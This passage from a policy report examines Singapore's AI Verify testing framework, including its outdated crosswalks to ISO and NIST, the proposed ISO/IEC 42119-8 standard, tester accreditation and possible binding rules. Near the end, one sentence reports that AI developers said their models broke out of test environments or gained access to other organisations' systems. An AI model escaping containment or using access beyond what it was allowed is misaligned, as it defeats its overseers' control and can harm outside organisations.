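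The ISO mapping lists a match for every control group in Annex A, but three groups, with 11 of the 38 controls, are matched only to a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations". The Future of Privacy Forum listed items under this heading as "in development" in January 2024, and the 2025 framework has no such heading. Most of the missing subjects now appear under accountability. The last column of the table gives the closest items in the 2025 framework, based on a comparison of wording, not an official mapping.

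| ISO control group | Controls | AI Verify match in the 2024 crosswalk | Closest items in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 AI policies | 3 | Organisational Considerations 12.7 | 9.1 |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Accountability 9.1, 9.3, 9.4; Organisational Considerations 12.4 | 9.5 for roles, 1.6 for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Organisational Considerations 12.1 | 9.12 |
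| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Safety 4.1.1, 4.3.1; Inclusive growth 11.1 | 4.2, 4.4, 11.1, 11.2 |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Checks from nine principles; Organisational Considerations 12.3–12.5 | Spread across the same principles, often under new numbers |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Reproducibility 3.4; Robustness 6.1; Data governance 8.1–8.3 | 3.2, 6.2, 8.1–8.3 |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Transparency 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.7 |
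| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Organisational Considerations 12.2 | 9.1 and 9.2, in part |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Accountability 9.6.1–9.8.1 | 9.3, 9.7 |

The AI Verify Foundation still presents the framework as mapped to ISO/IEC 42001, but the crosswalk's item numbers match the older checklist. A company that looked up A.3 in the crosswalk and then turned to the Foundation's 2025 document would find the wrong items. In that document, 9.1 covers AI policy, 9.3 covers suppliers and 9.4 covers taking systems out of use, while the check on roles has moved to 9.5.

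The 2023 NIST crosswalk has the same problem. Some of the item numbers it cites, such as Transparency 1.2.4 and Reproducibility 3.13, are not in the 2025 framework, and others now refer to different items. All five technical tests in the 2025 framework have numbers that the older checklist gave to process checks, so a reader who used the 2023 crosswalk with the 2025 framework would wrongly think that the crosswalk had mapped those tests, which it left out. Both NIST crosswalks list Accountability 9.1.1 beside Govern 4, but the number referred to internal structures in 2023 and refers to AI policy in 2025. The old 9.1.1 is now 9.5.1, which the 2025 crosswalk does not use.

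The 2025 NIST crosswalk uses the current framework's item numbers, so the two can be read side by side. A company using either of the older tables should match items by their wording rather than by number.

The organisations involved describe the crosswalks differently. The AI Verify Foundation said that the 2023 table would allow companies to use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. NIST is more careful, stating on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists these tables, that inclusion does not imply that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other", or that NIST endorses the resource mapped to the AI RMF. The tables support NIST's description. In a statement published by the AI Verify Foundation, Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, praised the ISO crosswalk as a practical step towards global harmonisation, but he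 did not say that AI Verify results would count towards conformity.

### From mapping standards to writing one

Singapore can map AI Verify to another framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, without changing that framework or asking anyone else to adopt the testing methods Singapore recommends. To influence how testers work abroad, it has to help write a standard, and other countries then have a say in the text.

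Singapore's proposal is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint release with IMDA, describes it as the first international standard of its kind. It would standardise methods for benchmarking and red teaming so that other testers could reproduce and compare the results. Participants in the Global AI Assurance Pilot had asked for this kind of consistency. The agencies say the proposal builds on the AI Verify Toolkit, the Starter Kit and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The proposal is much closer in subject to the Starter Kit than to the toolkit, which tests only conventional models.

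The document would cover systems that take text prompts and produce text. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, gives chatbots, summarisation, recommendation and code generation as examples. Red teaming would include attacks made through prompts but not methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The document would also explain how to interpret and record results, and describe the strengths and weaknesses of each testing method. It is meant to fill a gap left by ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a document in the same series on testing AI systems of all types, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025).

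The ISO proposal would not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, whereas the Starter Kit gives rules of thumb for how many to use. Two testers could both follow the ISO document but use very different numbers of prompts, and so get results with very different margins of error. Shared methods would make such differences easier to see, as long as both testers reported what they had done.

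ISO/IEC 42119-8 is due to be a technical specification, although the press release calls it a standard. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or there is not yet enough agreement for a full International Standard. They can contain requirements, and ISO can later turn them into standards.

The document is also at an early stage. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry on the website of Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, made up of more than 35 national bodies, was due to discuss it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. By June 2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning the committee has registered the project and a working group is responsible for the draft. The national bodies must still agree on the text before ISO can publish it.

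Standards bodies may have other proposals to consider. NIST is preparing its own draft standard on AI testing to submit to them, according to its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*.

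## Whether voluntary testing can stand in for certification

A company that has completed an AI Verify test may want to use the report in place of a certificate. Whether the report is an adequate substitute depends on what the certificate was for. A buyer wants information to help choose between products. A regulator wants evidence that the company has met a legal duty. A person who relies on the system without examining it, such as a patient, wants to know that it meets a set requirement.

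Voluntary testing can be useful to a buyer even without a pass mark. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, learns from a report that lists the tests, the number of cases and the results.

The report can serve as evidence for a regulator, but it does not fulfil a company's legal duties. Singapore has no AI-specific legislation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, so there is no AI statute under which the report could count as proof of compliance. A lender, for example, still has to obey data protection law, whatever its report shows.

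AI Verify cannot establish that a system meets a set requirement, because it has no thresholds. Two parties can agree on a threshold by contract. A hospital, for example, could require 95% of a chatbot's factual claims to be correct on an agreed set of questions, and hire an outside firm to check. A pass would show that the chatbot met the hospital's requirement, which other buyers might consider too low.

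### The case for voluntary testing

The case for keeping testing voluntary rests on four claims, each open to a serious objection.

**Test methods are too immature for fixed pass marks.** IMDA gave this reason for leaving thresholds out of the 2022 pilot. The UK government expressed a similar concern in its 2025 plan for the AI assurance market (firms that check AI systems for others). According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, standards for certifying assurance processes are hard to set in such a new market and may prove too static.

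The immaturity of testing methods is a good reason not to set a pass mark, but it does not justify letting each company choose its own test. The bank in the earlier example could report only the metric that shows no gap and omit the one that shows a 15-point gap. A regulator could make every lender report the same measure without deciding what figure is acceptable. Defenders can reply that AI Verify makes the choice of metric visible. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one process check calls for documents showing a strategy for selecting fairness metrics. An informed reader could challenge that strategy if the bank shares the report.

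AI Verify was originally meant to let buyers judge published test results for themselves. Lim, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, defends this approach more fully in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, arguing that demonstrable trust can partly substitute for a comprehensive AI law. In Lim's account, existing laws provide an enforceable minimum, Parliament legislates quickly when a specific gap becomes urgent, and testing lets companies prove what they have done.

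Companies also choose what to publish, and this voluntary disclosure works much better once testing is normal. Suppose 100 companies sell chatbots, ten of them test, and four of those get bad results and keep quiet. A buyer sees six good reports and 94 silent companies, only four of which are hiding anything, so the buyer can infer very little from silence. If all 100 had tested and only those with good results had published, every silent company would be hiding a bad result, and buyers could infer this.

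Many of the people affected by an AI system do not buy it. A loan applicant does not choose the bank's model and may never see a report on it. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information gave the example of an IKEA couch that has survived perhaps 25,000 jumps in testing, so that parents need not test it themselves. Teo called it unreasonable to expect users of AI to impose safety conditions on their own. A large organisation can write such conditions into its contracts with suppliers, but a member of the public using a free chatbot cannot.

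*Redefining AI safety* (2026), an article from Singapore's own regulator, IMDA, casts doubt on whether commercial demand gives companies enough reason to test. It quotes a rough estimate that one provider in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly, and it concludes that AI safety cannot rely on individual providers doing the right thing voluntarily. Teo, however, has argued that safety and innovation increasingly reinforce each other and that a trusted AI ecosystem may attract more business than one that is merely fast, as Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*.

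AI Verify also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so the company need not fix the fault, tell its customers or withdraw the system. However, the digital ministry told Parliament that many AI risks fall under broad legislation such as the Personal Data Protection Act and the Workplace Fairness Act (MDDI, 2025). Lim points to Singapore's record of enforcement, including penalties of S$1 million over a data breach at the health group SingHealth and S$27.45 million across nine financial institutions. Neither case was about AI, so they show that regulators are willing to act but not that they can detect a faulty model.

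Few usage figures exist to help settle whether demand is strong enough. By May 2026 the Global AI Assurance Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Md Nur dates that count from February 2025, when the earlier pilot began, so it probably combines the pilot's 17 applications with the 13 in the latest group. The total covers only projects that the Foundation helped to arrange, and does not show how many companies have completed an AI Verify report by themselves, published one or found a serious fault. The Foundation may not have those figures, since anyone can download the toolkit and run it privately.

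A small state gains more from compatibility than from rules of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Singapore as a likely "price-taker" in AI governance, one that must adapt to rules set by larger powers. Lim adds that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, through domestic law alone. Singapore therefore wants its testing to be accepted abroad. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said a wider road map on standards aims to make assurance earned in one market acceptable in another (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*).

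This is a good argument for using international standards but a weaker one for keeping them voluntary, since a Singapore law could require companies to follow them. Lim also concedes that assurance is worth little if nobody else recognises it. If neighbouring countries each demanded their own audits and labels, Singapore's tests would add to companies' costs without replacing any of those requirements.

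Seeking compatibility also means working closely with the large foreign companies whose products the tests cover. Google and Microsoft belong to the Foundation and have commented on its guidance, and they could favour tests that their products pass. Their expertise is also hard to replace, and IMDA controls the Foundation. Outsiders can look for weak tests because the software is open source and the guides are public, but they cannot easily see which tests the members argued against.

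### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. It addresses a problem for companies that want an outside test, which she summed up as "who can I trust as a tester?" Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) says companies found it hard to identify capable AI testing firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one.

*AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page the AI Verify Foundation published before applications opened, lists the criteria for accreditation. The Foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances, and capacity to deliver, and checks whether its declared business matches what it can do. Applicants must also show a commitment to business activity in Singapore, which has more to do with building a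 local industry than with competence.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The short term suits a field where test methods quickly become outdated. The Foundation charges no fees, to keep the barrier to entry low for capable firms.

On 14 October 2026 Ng Cher Pong of IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All except PwC had tested applications in the Sandbox's latest group. According to AsiaOne, Ng said accreditation recognises specific competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it would not help the bank find a tester for its conventional lending model.

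According to the AI Verify Foundation, a testing firm's accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that the systems it tests carry no risk. A test covers only an agreed set of risks at the time of testing. If a hospital buys a chatbot that an accredited firm has tested, and the developer later replaces the underlying language model, the old result does not cover the new version. The test may also miss problems that arise when the chatbot connects to the hospital's other systems. The hospital is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

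The programme helps the client most. A report from an accredited firm is less likely to contain basic errors, and a competent tester can warn the client against a misleading metric. But the client can still narrow the scope, keep the report private or release the system despite a bad result. The programme also has no stated requirement that accredited firms publish how many systems they test, so figures on use may remain scarce.

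The published accreditation criteria also omit independence. The 2024 generative AI framework described accreditation as a check on both testers' independence and their competence. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said at the Foundation's event in May that accreditation would let firms prove both. A tester that depends on a client for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and Resaro is a premier member of the Foundation that accredited it. Neither fact is evidence of bias, but a published rule on conflicts of interest would give buyers more reason to trust the results.

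### Certification and audit elsewhere

The table compares AI Verify with three other arrangements that a company might encounter.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | An AI system and the practices around it | The company, or a tester it hires | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | An independent certification body | Voluntary |
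| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system and how its provider manages it | The provider in most stand-alone uses, an outside body in some other cases | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois audits | Large developers of frontier models | An independent auditor | Compulsory from 2028 |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification includes the independent check that AI Verify lacks, and certifiers can seek accreditation themselves. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, examined BSI's competence, impartiality and consistency before accrediting it to certify organisations to the standard. Singapore's own accreditation programme for certifiers began on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). This programme is separate from the Foundation's scheme for testers.

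An auditor would look for evidence that the bank had assessed and dealt with the risk of a lending model treating men and women differently, but a certificate would not show that the model treats them alike. A buyer who cares about both the bank's management and the model's behaviour would need the certificate and the test results.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. In June 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

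Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems, with no outside body, in seven of the eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use, including credit. In the eighth area, biometrics, some systems need an outside assessor.

A bank in Singapore and a bank in the EU might therefore both test their own lending models. But the EU bank must test against requirements it did not write, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It must also sign a declaration that the system complies, and regulators can fine it if the system does not. But the Act sets no maximum for the 15-point gap, so the EU has not solved the problem of thresholds either.

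Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law is aimed at companies that build the most powerful models, whereas most of Singapore's testing guidance is for companies that build applications on such models or use them.

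### From voluntary scheme to binding rule

A voluntary scheme can also prepare the way for a compulsory one. Lim expects that Singapore's guidance could become required in practice, without any new law, if government purchasers, insurers and corporate customers begin to insist on it. The government could speed this up by using its own tools when it tests and deploys AI in public services. Regulators would also learn what works before deciding what to mandate.

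Singapore's cybersecurity label for connected devices offers a limited test of this idea. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Cyber Security Agency said it would explore requiring internet-connected cameras to meet Level 2 of the label. The agency would also keep reviewing whether more devices should have to meet minimum standards. This shows that the government is willing to consider turning a label into a rule, although it has only said it would explore doing so for cameras.

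AI Verify would be harder to turn into a mandatory standard. The cybersecurity label has levels, so a rule can specify which one a camera must reach. A rule requiring lenders to complete AI Verify would make them run tests and answer the checklist, but a lender whose tests showed a 15-point gap would comply as fully as one whose tests showed none. For the rule to limit such gaps, IMDA or a sector regulator would first have to set the thresholds that IMDA has so far left out.

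Sector regulators are better placed to do this, because they know how AI is used in their sectors and already have powers over the companies. In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when supervising it. In medicine, the Health Sciences Authority requires licensing and registration for medical software. Under a trial scheme, it relaxes these requirements for AI software that selected public healthcare institutions develop and use, in return for safeguards such as clinician oversight and notice before deployment. The regulator decides which safeguards are enough, whereas AI Verify leaves that judgement to the company.

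Lim identifies a risk that neither sector rules nor AI Verify handles well. If an attacker abroad uses an AI model against targets in Singapore, there may be no local company for regulators to supervise or testers to work with. Such cases fall to the security agencies or future legislation.

Teo raised the prospect of a stricter system on 17 September 2026, after several AI developers reported that their models had broken out of test environments or gained access to other organisations' systems. She compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover matters from aircraft manufacturing to airport management (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. She cited AI Verify among Singapore's efforts so far and said that safeguards for advanced AI needed more research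 and testing.

The comparison with aviation suggests that voluntary testing is a step towards firmer requirements. An airline cannot fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, even if it gives them the test results. Teo was more explicit about the role of testing on 2 October, when she said that evaluating powerful models supplies the evidence needed to decide what limits to set for AI systems (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*).

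Over the following weeks, the government announced no binding AI requirement. On 6 October it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, responded in Parliament to a proposal for a national registry that would let others verify an AI agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Lau supported the proposal's aims but said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a registry might eventually be needed. MAS is developing a system with financial institutions and AI firms to verify an agent's identity and authority before it carries out a transaction.
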